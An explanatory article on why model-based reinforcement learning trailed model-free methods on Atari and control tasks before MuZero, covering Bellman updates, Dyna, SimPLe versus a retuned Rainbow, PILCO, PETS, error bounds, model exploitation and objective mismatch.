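# Why model-based reinforcement learning lagged behind model-free methods, and how value-equivalent models such as MuZero caught up

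## What are model-based and model-free reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. A model-free method learns a rule for acting, or an estimate of how good each situation is, directly from experience. A model-based method uses an environment model, a function that predicts what follows an action, and chooses actions based on those predictions. Some model-based programs start with a perfect model because a programmer has written in the rules of the game, while others have to learn the model.

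Learned models performed poorly for a long time, especially in video games, where the agent sees only the screen. That changed with MuZero, a program from the DeepMind laboratory that learns its own model and plans with it. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) reported in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that MuZero matched the best planning program at board games and beat the best model-free agents at Atari games.

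### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state $s$, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard. The agent picks an action $a$, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. The transition function $p(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A single video frame breaks that condition because it does not show which way a ball is moving. Agents for video games therefore commonly build their state from several recent frames.

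The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Comparing policies requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times. By convention, later rewards are shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the total, called the return, is $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$ The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a mild incentive to reach the reward sooner. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward would count. The value function $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$.

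The value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes after, and this lets an agent compute values one step at a time. The step is the Bellman update, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It takes any guess $v$ at the values and produces a new guess:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big]$$

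The inner sum runs over possible next states $s'$ and weights the guessed value $v(s')$ of each by its probability. The bracket adds the expected immediate reward $r(s,a)$. The outer sum averages over the actions that the policy might take, and $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ denotes the whole operation. If the agent keeps repeating the update, any first guess converges to $v_\pi$. If it uses the value of the best action in each state instead of the policy's average, the procedure is called value iteration and finds the values of the best possible policy. Each pass of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

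The formula contains $r$ and $p$, and an agent usually knows neither. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two families by how they handle this. A model-free agent estimates the averages from samples taken in the real environment. A model-based agent learns approximations to $r$ and $p$ and uses them to compute the update.

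### One value, computed two ways

An example is a game with a state A, a state B and an end state whose value is 0. In A the agent can go left, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the game, or right, which gives no reward and usually leads to B but sometimes ends the game. In B either action gives a reward of 10 and ends the game, so the value of B is 10, which the agent has already learned. The discount factor is 0.9, and in A the agent's policy chooses left or right with equal probability. In ten visits to A, the agent goes left five times and right five times, and the right moves lead to B, B, the end, B and B.

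The model-free agent computes a target after each visit, namely the reward plus the discounted value of the state where it landed. A left move gives 5. A right move that reaches B gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and a right move that ends the game gives 0. The agent then shifts its estimate toward the target:

$$V(A) \leftarrow V(A) + \eta\,\big[\, r + \gamma V(s') - V(A) \,\big]$$

This rule is temporal-difference learning, and $\eta$ is the step size. If $\eta$ is $1/n$ at the $n$th visit, the estimate is the average of the targets so far. After ten visits, it is (5 × 5 + 4 × 9 + 0) / 10 = 6.1. The agent stores this estimate and can discard its record of the visits.

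The model-based agent uses the same ten visits to fill in a table of estimated transition probabilities. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual method, which is to divide the number of times a next state followed an action in a given state by the number of times the agent took that action there.

| State | Action | Next state | Count | Estimated probability | Reward |
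|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | end | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 5 |
| A | right | B | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A | right | end | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0 |

One Bellman update with these entries gives 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0)] = 6.1.

The two answers agree because both agents averaged the same ten transitions, one as they arrived and the other after sorting them. Both estimates therefore have the same sampling error. If the right move actually reaches B only 70% of the time, the value of A is 5.65 and both agents are equally wrong. So the model by itself added no information.

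A model does add flexibility. Suppose the agent stops using the coin and chooses the better action, and the payment in B then falls from 10 to 5. Before the change, going right was worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2, against 5 for left. The model-based agent puts the new payment into its table, gets 3.6 for right, and switches to left at once. A model-free agent that stores one value per action still has 7.2 for right. Even after it has learned that B is now worth 5, it must go right about eight more times, with the averaging rule above, before its estimate for right falls below 5. A larger step size would reduce that number, but each correction would still require a real move.

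### What an agent can do with a model

Moerland and colleagues define a model as reversible access to the dynamics of the environment. An agent in the real environment can only continue from its current state, but with a model it can return to states repeatedly, in any order, and try different actions.

The most obvious way to use a model is to search before acting. The agent simulates its possible actions from the current state, then the actions that could follow, down to some depth. It scores each branch by adding the rewards predicted along it to the value function's estimate at its end. It then takes the first action of the best branch and searches again from the next state. Exhaustive search grows exponentially with depth, so practical methods such as Monte Carlo tree search concentrate their simulations on branches that look promising. A rollout, meaning a sequence of steps simulated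 inside the model, uses computation but no new experience. van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, tested search in a small maze of four connected rooms, with a learned table as the model, and the agent learned faster when it searched deeper.

A model can also generate simulated experience for an agent to learn from. The classic design is Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1990. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes its simplest form, Dyna-Q, which builds on a model-free rule called Q-learning. Q-learning keeps a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state and moves it toward $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. In Dyna-Q, the agent acts, applies this rule to what happened, and records the transition in a table that serves as its model.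 Before it acts again, it plans by applying the same rule to $K$ simulated transitions, each produced by drawing a past state and action and looking up the recorded result.

*Reinforcement Learning* traces plain Q-learning through a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 at the far end, using $\gamma = 0.9$ and a step size of 1. After the first episode, only the last cell has a value for moving forward, which is 1. The middle cell gets its value of 0.9 in the second episode and the first cell gets 0.81 in the third, because each update carries value back by only one step. A Dyna agent has recorded all the transitions it needs by the end of the first episode, so it can compute the 0.9 and the 0.81 with a few simulated updates before it moves again.

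A less obvious use of a model is to help the agent learn a better representation of what it observes. An agent that plays from images needs a neural network to compress each frame into a latent state, an internal vector that the policy and value function take as input. When rewards are rare, they offer little guidance on what this vector should contain. If the network must also predict what comes next, it receives a training signal at every step. The richer latent state can improve the agent's play even if the agent never simulates anything with the model. An agent can also combine several uses of a model. As *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) points out, MuZero's search both selects the actions and supplies the targets from which the policy learns.

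### Experience replay, and why a model should help

Many agents usually called model-free do something close to Dyna. They store past transitions in a buffer, each with its state, action, reward and next state, and train on random batches drawn from it. Long-Ji Lin introduced this technique, called experience replay, in 1992. It lets the agent learn from each transition many times, and because each batch mixes old and new transitions, the network avoids training on nearly identical consecutive frames.

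Van Hasselt and colleagues observe that if an agent queried a perfect learned model only at states and actions from its own past, the result would be indistinguishable from experience replay. An imperfect model used that way should therefore do no better than the stored data, and it takes more computation. For linear value functions, a linear model fitted to the data and then fully solved gives exactly the same answer as a model-free least-squares method. A model's advantage has to come from predicting things that the stored data doesn't contain, such as what would follow an action the agent has never tried in its present state.

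There are good reasons to expect such an advantage. Model-free agents need a great deal of data. *Reinforcement Learning* cites strong Atari agents that use millions of frames, equivalent to many days of play, to reach a level that people reach in minutes, and a robot hand that needed 100 years of simulated practice to handle a Rubik's cube. A model can learn how the environment works from every transition, even one that brings no reward, while a value estimate mostly cannot use that information. Lookahead also lets the agent adapt its choice to its exact position instead of relying entirely on how well a policy generalises from earlier ones. The dynamics often stay the same when the goal changes, so an agent can train a model on data without any rewards and later plan with it for whatever reward its designer picks, just as the agent in A could respond to the new payment in B without another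 visit. However, searching before every move takes far longer than one pass through a policy network.

### The Atari benchmark

Researchers settled most of these arguments by testing algorithms on old video games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a common interface to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1977 games console. The agent receives the screen, 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours at 60 frames a second, and chooses among 18 actions, which are nine joystick positions with or without the button pressed. The reward is the change in the game's score. The games differ enough that a program cannot do well on all of them with tricks that suit only one. In 2015 DQN, a network that combined Q-learning with experience replay, became the first algorithm to reach human level in a large share of the games, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning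 Environment* (2017).

Later work mostly reports results on 57 Atari games, often after 200 million frames per game, which is about 39 days of play. Atari 100k, a harsher test of sample efficiency, allows about 100,000 actions per game, or two hours of play, on 26 games. It includes only games that model-free agents could already solve in 2019, so it leaves out those that require long exploration.

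Raw scores in different games are not comparable, so papers convert them to a human-normalised score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives the formula:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{A - R}{|H - R|}$$

$A$ is the agent's average score, $R$ the average of random play and $H$ that of a professional game tester. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the tester 30.5, according to the reference table in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). An agent that averages 16.1 therefore gets 14.4 / 28.8, or 50%. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and the tester 14.6, so an agent that averages 0, level with its opponent, gets 59%.

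The median is a safer summary of these scores than the mean, which a single game can inflate. A game of Pong stops at 21 points, so even perfect play earns only 118%, while other games have almost no ceiling. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) reports an agent with a mean of 551% and a median of 128% over the same 57 games, and attributes much of the gap to Video Pinball alone. Newer papers often add the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. The best human players score far above 100%. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, ran the human world records through the same formula and got a median of about 4,400%.

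A chess or Go program can use the game's rules as a perfect simulator. Atari agents normally have no simulator to plan with, but this is only a convention of the benchmark. The emulator can save and restore its state, so it could also serve as a perfect model. Bellemare and colleagues tested this too. With the emulator as the model, their two search methods together beat every learning agent and simple baseline on 49 of 55 games. In Asterix, the better search method scored 290,700, against 987 for the best learning agent. The comparison was uneven, because the learning agents were simple linear ones from before deep networks were widely used, and the search took around 15 seconds per action. Still, the results are strong evidence that planning works in these games when the model is right.

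Robots, factories and digital assistants have no command to save and restore their state, and Atari played without using the emulator's stands in for such tasks. In these settings an agent must either learn a model of the dynamics or act without one, and until MuZero appeared in late 2019, the best Atari agents were model-free.

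## How far behind were model-based methods before 2019?

Planning was already the strongest approach wherever a programmer could supply the rules. Methods that had to learn a model lagged behind model-free methods, and they lagged most when the input was only images.

### Planning with exact rules

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016 after learning partly from databases of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains that Go needed machine learning because nobody had found good hand-written rules for judging a position.

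*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that relied on special features of Go and applied the resulting program, AlphaZero, to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). A neural network takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to decide which lines of play to simulate. AlphaZero picks its move according to how often the search tried each one, and the network then trains on those frequencies and the results of the games.

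AlphaZero played 100-game matches against leading programs in chess, shogi and Go, at one minute per move. It beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. In Go, it won 60 games and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. In chess it examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its practice games.

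In chess and Go, model-free methods were far behind AlphaZero, which did not have to learn a model because it was given the rules. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, its search used the rules to work out the position after each simulated move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of a game. Since the rules are exact, a position simulated twenty moves ahead is as accurate as one simulated a single move ahead.

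### Model-free agents on Atari

On Atari, by contrast, the best results after DQN all came from model-free agents. Rainbow combined DQN with six published improvements. One of them, the multi-step return, adds up several real rewards before relying on a value estimate. IMPALA, Ape-X and R2D2 ran many copies of a game in parallel to feed one learner, and R2D2 also gave its network a memory. The table shows their human-normalised scores over 57 games, as Schrittwieser and colleagues collected them.

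| Agent | Year | Median score | Mean score | Frames per game | Equivalent playing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 2018 | 231% | not given | 200 million | 39 days |
| IMPALA | 2018 | 192% | 958% | 200 million | 39 days |
| Ape-X | 2018 | 434% | 1,696% | 22.8 billion | 12 years |
| R2D2 | 2019 | 1,921% | 4,025% | 37.5 billion | 20 years |

Some of this progress came from more data, since R2D2 trained on almost 190 times as many frames as Rainbow. Better algorithms also helped. LASER, a model-free agent from 2019, reached a median of 431% with 200 million frames. Ape-X had a similar score but used more than 100 times as much data.

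No agent with a learned model came close to these scores. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) quotes a statement from *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that there had been "no clear demonstration of successful planning with a learned model" on the benchmark. A 2015 network could predict the screen with low error for hundreds of steps in some games, but nobody had turned such predictions into competitive play. Two attempts from 2018, one in the style of Dyna and one with tree search, each covered only five or six games, and the paper on the tree search attempt mostly documented failures.

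### SimPLe, an agent trained inside predicted video

Kaiser and colleagues set out to meet that challenge with SimPLe (Simulated Policy Learning). SimPLe plays the real game briefly and records what happens. It then trains a network on that data to predict the next frame, and trains a policy on the network's predictions as if they were the game. The improved policy collects more data from the real game, and the cycle repeats.

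The prediction network takes the last four frames and an action. It outputs a probability for each of 256 colour values at every pixel, along with a predicted reward. Most of an Atari screen is background that hardly changes, so the training signal excludes any pixel whose correct colour already has a probability above 97%. This leaves more of the training signal for small objects that matter, such as the ball in Pong.

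Four frames of a game don't always determine what comes next. In Kung Fu Master, the screen looks the same each time the player has cleared a group of opponents, but the next group may vary. A network that makes a single prediction tends to blur the possibilities together, so SimPLe's network also generates random bits that select one possible future, which it can render sharply.

The policy learns through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard model-free algorithm. Each rollout starts from a real stored frame and lasts only 50 steps because prediction errors build up. The value function estimates the reward that would come after that.

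SimPLe collects 6,400 steps at random and then 6,400 more in each of 15 rounds, for a total of 102,400 steps, or 114 minutes of play. The policy trains for 15.2 million simulated steps, about 150 for every real one. The learned model takes about 32 milliseconds per frame and the emulator takes 0.4, so the model runs about 80 times slower than the game it imitates. At that speed, the simulated steps alone take more than five days on one graphics processor.

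Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe with Rainbow and with PPO trained on the real game. In more than half of the 26 games, Rainbow needed at least twice as much experience to match SimPLe's score, and in Freeway over ten times as much. SimPLe scored 62,584 in Crazy Climber, well above the human tester's 35,829. In Pong it averaged 12.8, close to the tester's 14.6, while Rainbow with the same amount of data was still losing almost every point.

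SimPLe also had clear failures. In Atlantis and Battle Zone, the bullets are so small that they tended to vanish from the predicted frames. In Private Eye, the model could not follow the player's abrupt moves between scenes, and SimPLe scored 35 against the tester's 69,571. In Pong, the predicted ball sometimes split in two, but the policy still learned to play.

Results also varied widely from run to run. The five Pong runs had a standard deviation of 17.2, on a scale from −21 to 21. In some Freeway runs, the policy converged before the chicken had got far up the road, so the model had little data from that part of the game and the chicken could disappear from its predictions.

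SimPLe's advantage was that it learned faster from very little data. It did poorly with 20,000 steps and was nearly as good with 50,000 as with 100,000. It kept improving up to 500,000 steps, but by then ordinary PPO had caught up. Kaiser and colleagues acknowledged that its final scores were mostly below those of the best model-free agents.

### Rainbow on the same budget

That case depended on how well Rainbow could do with the same amount of data. Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow, but only on Pong and for runs of a million steps. With those settings, Rainbow waited 20,000 steps before its first update, a fifth of the 100,000-step budget, and then updated once every four steps.

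van Hasselt and colleagues changed three main settings. Their Rainbow started learning after 1,600 steps, updated after every step, and used 20-step returns instead of 3-step ones, so a reward could affect the value of a state 20 steps earlier in a single update. They also used a smaller network and a slightly higher learning rate, and did not search exhaustively for the best settings.

This version of Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and exceeded it by about 25% at 100,000. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that it won 17 of the 26 games, although the scores in their table give 16. They also tested the changes separately and found that updating at every step mattered most. Making each batch four times larger instead replays just as much data, but it worked significantly worse. With 5-step returns, Rainbow only matched SimPLe.

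The comparison used the results in SimPLe's first preprint, which Kaiser and colleagues later improved. The SimPLe scores in the table below come from the later version.

| Game | Random play | SimPLe | Rainbow, settings of Kaiser and colleagues | Rainbow, settings of van Hasselt and colleagues | Human tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 10,781 | 62,584 | 12,558 | 16,185 | 35,829 |
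| Pong | −20.7 | 12.8 | −19.5 | −19.3 | 14.6 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 16.4 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 30.5 |
| Freeway | 0 | 16.7 | 0.1 | 27.9 | 29.6 |
| Road Runner | 12 | 5,641 | 524 | 9,600 | 7,845 |
| James Bond | 29 | 101 | 62 | 302 | 303 |
| Hero | 1,027 | 2,657 | 2,676 | 6,857 | 30,826 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 35 | 42 | 98 | 69,571 |

With these later scores, each agent wins 13 of the 26 games, as Kaiser and colleagues note in their final version. The human-normalised scores are also close. The median is about 13% for SimPLe and 16% for the retuned Rainbow, while the mean is about 33% for SimPLe and 29% for Rainbow. Rainbow's median was about 3% with the settings Kaiser and colleagues had used, so most of SimPLe's apparent lead came from Rainbow being poorly tuned.

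A tie was still a bad result for learned models, because their main advantage was supposed to be learning from less data. Rainbow also needed much less computation to match SimPLe. It trained on 3.2 million samples from its replay buffer, compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million simulated steps, and reading a stored transition takes far less computation than generating one with a large network.

van Hasselt and colleagues had predicted something like this, since replay is equivalent to a perfect model at the states and actions in the buffer. They describe both agents with one loop, in which the agent takes some real steps, updates its model, and then trains on samples from the model. SimPLe takes 6,400 real steps per round and then usually 800,000 simulated ones. Rainbow takes one real step and then draws 32 stored transitions, with the replay buffer as its model. Seen this way, Rainbow also plans,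 because it uses extra computation to improve its policy without new data.

The equivalence does not fully apply to SimPLe. Its rollouts started from stored frames, but the current policy chose the actions, so the model could predict the results of moves the agent had never made. This may have given SimPLe an advantage over replay in games like Pong and Crazy Climber, but across all 26 games any such advantage was too small to put it ahead.

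van Hasselt and colleagues did not conclude that models are useless. They expected more from models that help an agent choose its next action, or that work backward from a stored state to guess what led there. A wrong backward guess mostly changes the value of a state that doesn't exist, which does less damage than a wrong update to a real one. In their small four-room maze, backward planning learned faster than forward planning, although replay was slightly better than the backward model late in training.

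### Where learned models were ahead

Learned models did lead in one area, the control of physical systems whose state is a short list of numbers. An early success was PILCO, published in 2011 and described at length in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015). In its standard test, the controller pushes a cart left or right along a track to swing up a pole hanging from the cart and balance it. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed.

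PILCO's model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates how uncertain each of its predictions is, with more uncertainty where there is little data. PILCO carries this uncertainty through a simulated trial of 2.5 seconds, calculates the expected penalty, and adjusts the controller to reduce it. Then it runs the new controller on the real system and adds the results to its data. In simulation it solved the task in about 95% of runs after 15 to 20 seconds of experience, and with a real cart and pole it needed 17.5 seconds. Other reinforcement learning methods that started from scratch needed at least ten times as much experience. *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017), which introduced a rival method, similarly found that PILCO needed about 16 seconds on a simulated cart and pole.

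PILCO could not scale to images because the computation needed for each prediction grows with the square of the number of data points and roughly with the cube of the number of state variables. If each pixel is a state variable, an Atari screen has 33,600 of them.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) used neural networks to extend the approach to larger systems. Its method, PETS, trains five networks on different random resamplings of the same data. The networks disagree where data are scarce, so their disagreement shows how uncertain the model is. To choose an action, PETS simulates many action sequences, each with 20 sampled futures, and takes the first action of the best sequence. It then plans again from the new state.

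Chua and colleagues tested PETS, a model-based method, on the cart and pole, two tasks with a seven-jointed robot arm, and the half-cheetah, a simulated running body. On all four tasks, it matched the final performance of PPO, a model-free method, in fewer than 100 trials. On the half-cheetah, it needed 125 times less data than PPO and 8 times less than Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a more data-efficient model-free method. They presented PETS's final performance as an exception, since model-based methods usually learned faster than model-free ones but ended up with worse policies.

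Both methods also had an easier job than an Atari agent because, besides the short state, they were given the formula for the cost or reward and only had to learn how the system moves. The lead did not extend to every system of this kind. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) retested PETS alongside a newer method, DPETS. PETS did fairly well on a pendulum and on one of the robot-arm tasks, though it learned slowly. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, DPETS scored almost four times as high as PETS within 400,000 steps. In the paper's results, PETS reached only about a quarter of the return that SAC reached after 3 million steps.

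## Why was it hard to plan with a learned transition model?

Learned models did badly on Atari partly because their input was images. A network trained to predict pixels uses most of its capacity on the background and is slow to produce each frame. Whatever the kind of state, errors also grow when a model runs on its own predictions, planners tend to pick plans that the model overrates, and the usual training objective rewards accuracy that the agent may not need.

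### Training on pixels

The simplest way to train a frame predictor is to minimise the squared error averaged over all pixels, which gives every pixel the same weight. The ball in Pong covers about 8 of an Atari frame's 33,600 pixels, or 0.02%.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the ball is white on a black background. A network that predicts the background perfectly but leaves out the ball gets 8 of the 33,600 pixels wrong by 1, so its mean squared error is 0.00024. A network that puts the ball in the right place but makes the whole frame 0.0155 too bright, about 4 levels on a 256-level scale, has the same error and therefore the same training loss. Yet an agent could play from the second network's frames and not from the first's.

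Oh, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games*, built the first network to predict Atari screens far ahead. It compresses the last four frames into 2,048 numbers, transforms them according to the action, and decodes the result into the next frame. For each game, they trained it on about 500,000 frames of DQN's play. In Freeway, the network correctly predicted, 257 steps ahead, that the player's character would leave the top of the screen and reappear at the bottom. But in Space Invaders it had trouble predicting the bullets, which Oh and colleagues explain by noting that missing such a small object adds very little to the squared error.

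They also trained a version that did not receive the action, so it could predict the cars and enemies but not the player's own character. In every game except Seaquest, its squared error over 100 steps was not much worse than the full network's, because the character fills little of the screen. But when DQN had to play from predicted frames, it scored much higher over long predictions with the full network than with the version that ignored actions. If the full network restarted from real frames every few steps, DQN did almost as well as it did on real frames. With a restart only every 100 steps, it still did much better than random play in three of the five games.

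These predictions were good enough to play from, but the network did not predict rewards, so an agent could not use it to search for high-scoring plans. Oh and colleagues instead used it for exploration: whenever DQN was due to make a random move, it chose the action whose predicted frame looked least like the frames it had seen recently. This raised DQN's score in Q*bert from 3,876 to 8,238, about the same as using the emulator to look one step ahead (7,969).

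### Compounding error

To simulate many steps, a model has to take its own output as input. If it has a 99% chance of being right at each step, and the errors are independent, it completes a 50-step rollout without an error about 61% of the time, a 100-step rollout about 37% of the time, and a 500-step rollout less than 1% of the time.

A single early error can make all later predictions wrong. In one example from Oh and colleagues, a variant of their network placed the player's character one or two pixels off in the fourth predicted frame. The real character had reached a crossroads, but the predicted one was still in the corridor. The next action moved the real character up, while the predicted one could not turn and kept moving right. A few steps later, the two sequences showed entirely different scenes.

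A result called the simulation lemma limits how much these errors can distort the value of a policy. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the model's expected reward is never off by more than $\epsilon_R$ in any state. Suppose also that for every state and policy, the true and predicted next-state probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon_T$ in the $L_1$ norm, meaning the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. Then the true value $V^\pi$ and the value $\hat{V}^\pi$ computed in the model satisfy, for every state $s$ and policy $\pi$:

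$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat{V}^\pi(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The $L_1$ distance counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it shouldn't be, so an $\epsilon_T$ of 0.02 means that the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong states. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly how many future steps count. It is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 333 at $\gamma = 0.997$, two common settings for Atari. Reward errors are multiplied by this horizon once, but transition errors are multiplied by it twice, because the model can go wrong at each step and each mistake can affect all later rewards. The squared factor is 10,000 at 0.99 and about 111,000 at 0.997. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this quadratic growth as the reason some researchers keep rollouts under about 10 steps.

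The lemma is much too pessimistic at these settings, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed. The standard proof adds a fresh $\epsilon_T$ of error at every step, as if probability already in the wrong place could go wrong again. The total soon exceeds 100% of the probability. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions over states. At least a fraction $1-\epsilon_T/2$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. With 1% misplaced per step, that is 37% after 100 steps, the same figure as in the rollout calculation above. If $\delta = \epsilon_T/2$ is the share of probability misplaced per step, their bound works out as

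$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat{V}^\pi(s)| \le \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_R + \gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)}$$

The table works out both bounds for a model with perfect reward predictions.

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Probability misplaced per step | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
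| 0.997 | 333 | 0.1% | 111 | 83 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 1% | 1,108 | 256 |

In the last row, the lemma's error bound is 1,108, but the value cannot exceed 333, so the bound gives no information. The same is true whenever the misplaced probability exceeds about 1% per step at a discount factor of 0.99, or 0.3% at 0.997.

Even the better bound permits large errors, and Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it exactly. An agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ its value is 100. The model is almost right, but at each step it predicts a 1% chance of moving to a second state that gives no reward and can't be left. The value computed in the model is therefore 50.3. If an agent follows the policy that is best according to a model, its value can fall below that of the truly best policy by up to twice the bound.

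Both bounds describe the worst case. A model that confuses two states with the same value still estimates that value correctly, and neither bound takes this into account.

### Model exploitation

A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted return, so it favours plans that the model overrates. Suppose every plan is worth exactly 0 and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10 plans will appear to be worth about 1.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Comparing more plans with a flawed model therefore raises the predicted return of the chosen plan without raising its actual return.

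The best-known example is from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). Its model has two networks. The first compresses each frame into a short vector and is trained with a reconstruction loss, so it must be able to redraw the frame from the vector. The second is a recurrent network that predicts a probability distribution for the next vector. Both were trained on 10,000 games of random play. An evolutionary algorithm trains the agent, a controller with about a thousand parameters.

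Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a scenario from the shooting game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs from across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Its input included the hidden state of the model's recurrent network, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

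To counter this, they made the model more random. A setting called the temperature controls how widely the model samples its next vector, and they trained a controller at each of five temperatures.

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

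At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, so the controller got an almost perfect score in the model. In the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which averages 210. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller beat the previous best published score of 820. Temperatures above that made the simulated game too hard to learn from. Raising the temperature worked, but the scores varied widely between games, and finding the right temperature required tests in the real game.

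Exploitation is a risk only when the agent optimises against the model's predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber also built a model of a car-racing game, but the controller trained in the real game and used the model's two networks only to process its input. The controller averaged 906 points, enough to count as solving the task, compared with 632 without the recurrent network's hidden state.

### Objective mismatch

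Agents usually train a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, then use it to get reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named and measured the gap between these two goals in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of the cart and pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah with PETS, and compared each model's likelihood with the reward PETS earned by planning with it. Likelihood is the probability a model assigned to the real next states in test data. Models with a higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear relationship on data that covered the whole range of states.

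They then took a cart-and-pole model with which PETS earned a reward of 176, and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood, which measures the model's accuracy. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. The planner's actions with the original and altered models looked similar except around one moment, when a small change in the model's predictions sent the plan off course. Because the changes were chosen to do harm, the result shows that an accurate model can be bad for control, but not that this happens often.

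Lambert and colleagues also tested a partial remedy, giving more weight in training to states near an expert's path. With this weighting, PETS learned the cart-pole task from less data. But the method requires knowing a good path in advance, which is what the agent is supposed to find.

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (September 2026) tested models with the same total error. Their agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid. Six of the 12 numbers in its state matter, such as those for the agent's position and whether it is carrying the key. The other six describe distractions, such as an object that moves at random. They made flawed models by adding noise to the true transition function, and gave each model to the same planner, which searched four steps ahead.

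Two of these models had nearly the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. One had noise only on the distractions and reached the goal in 97% of episodes, as often as a perfect model. The other had most of its noise on the six relevant numbers and succeeded in 37%. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the six relevant numbers, where −1 would mean that a larger error always went with less success. Errors on the relevant numbers did more harm when planning was deeper.

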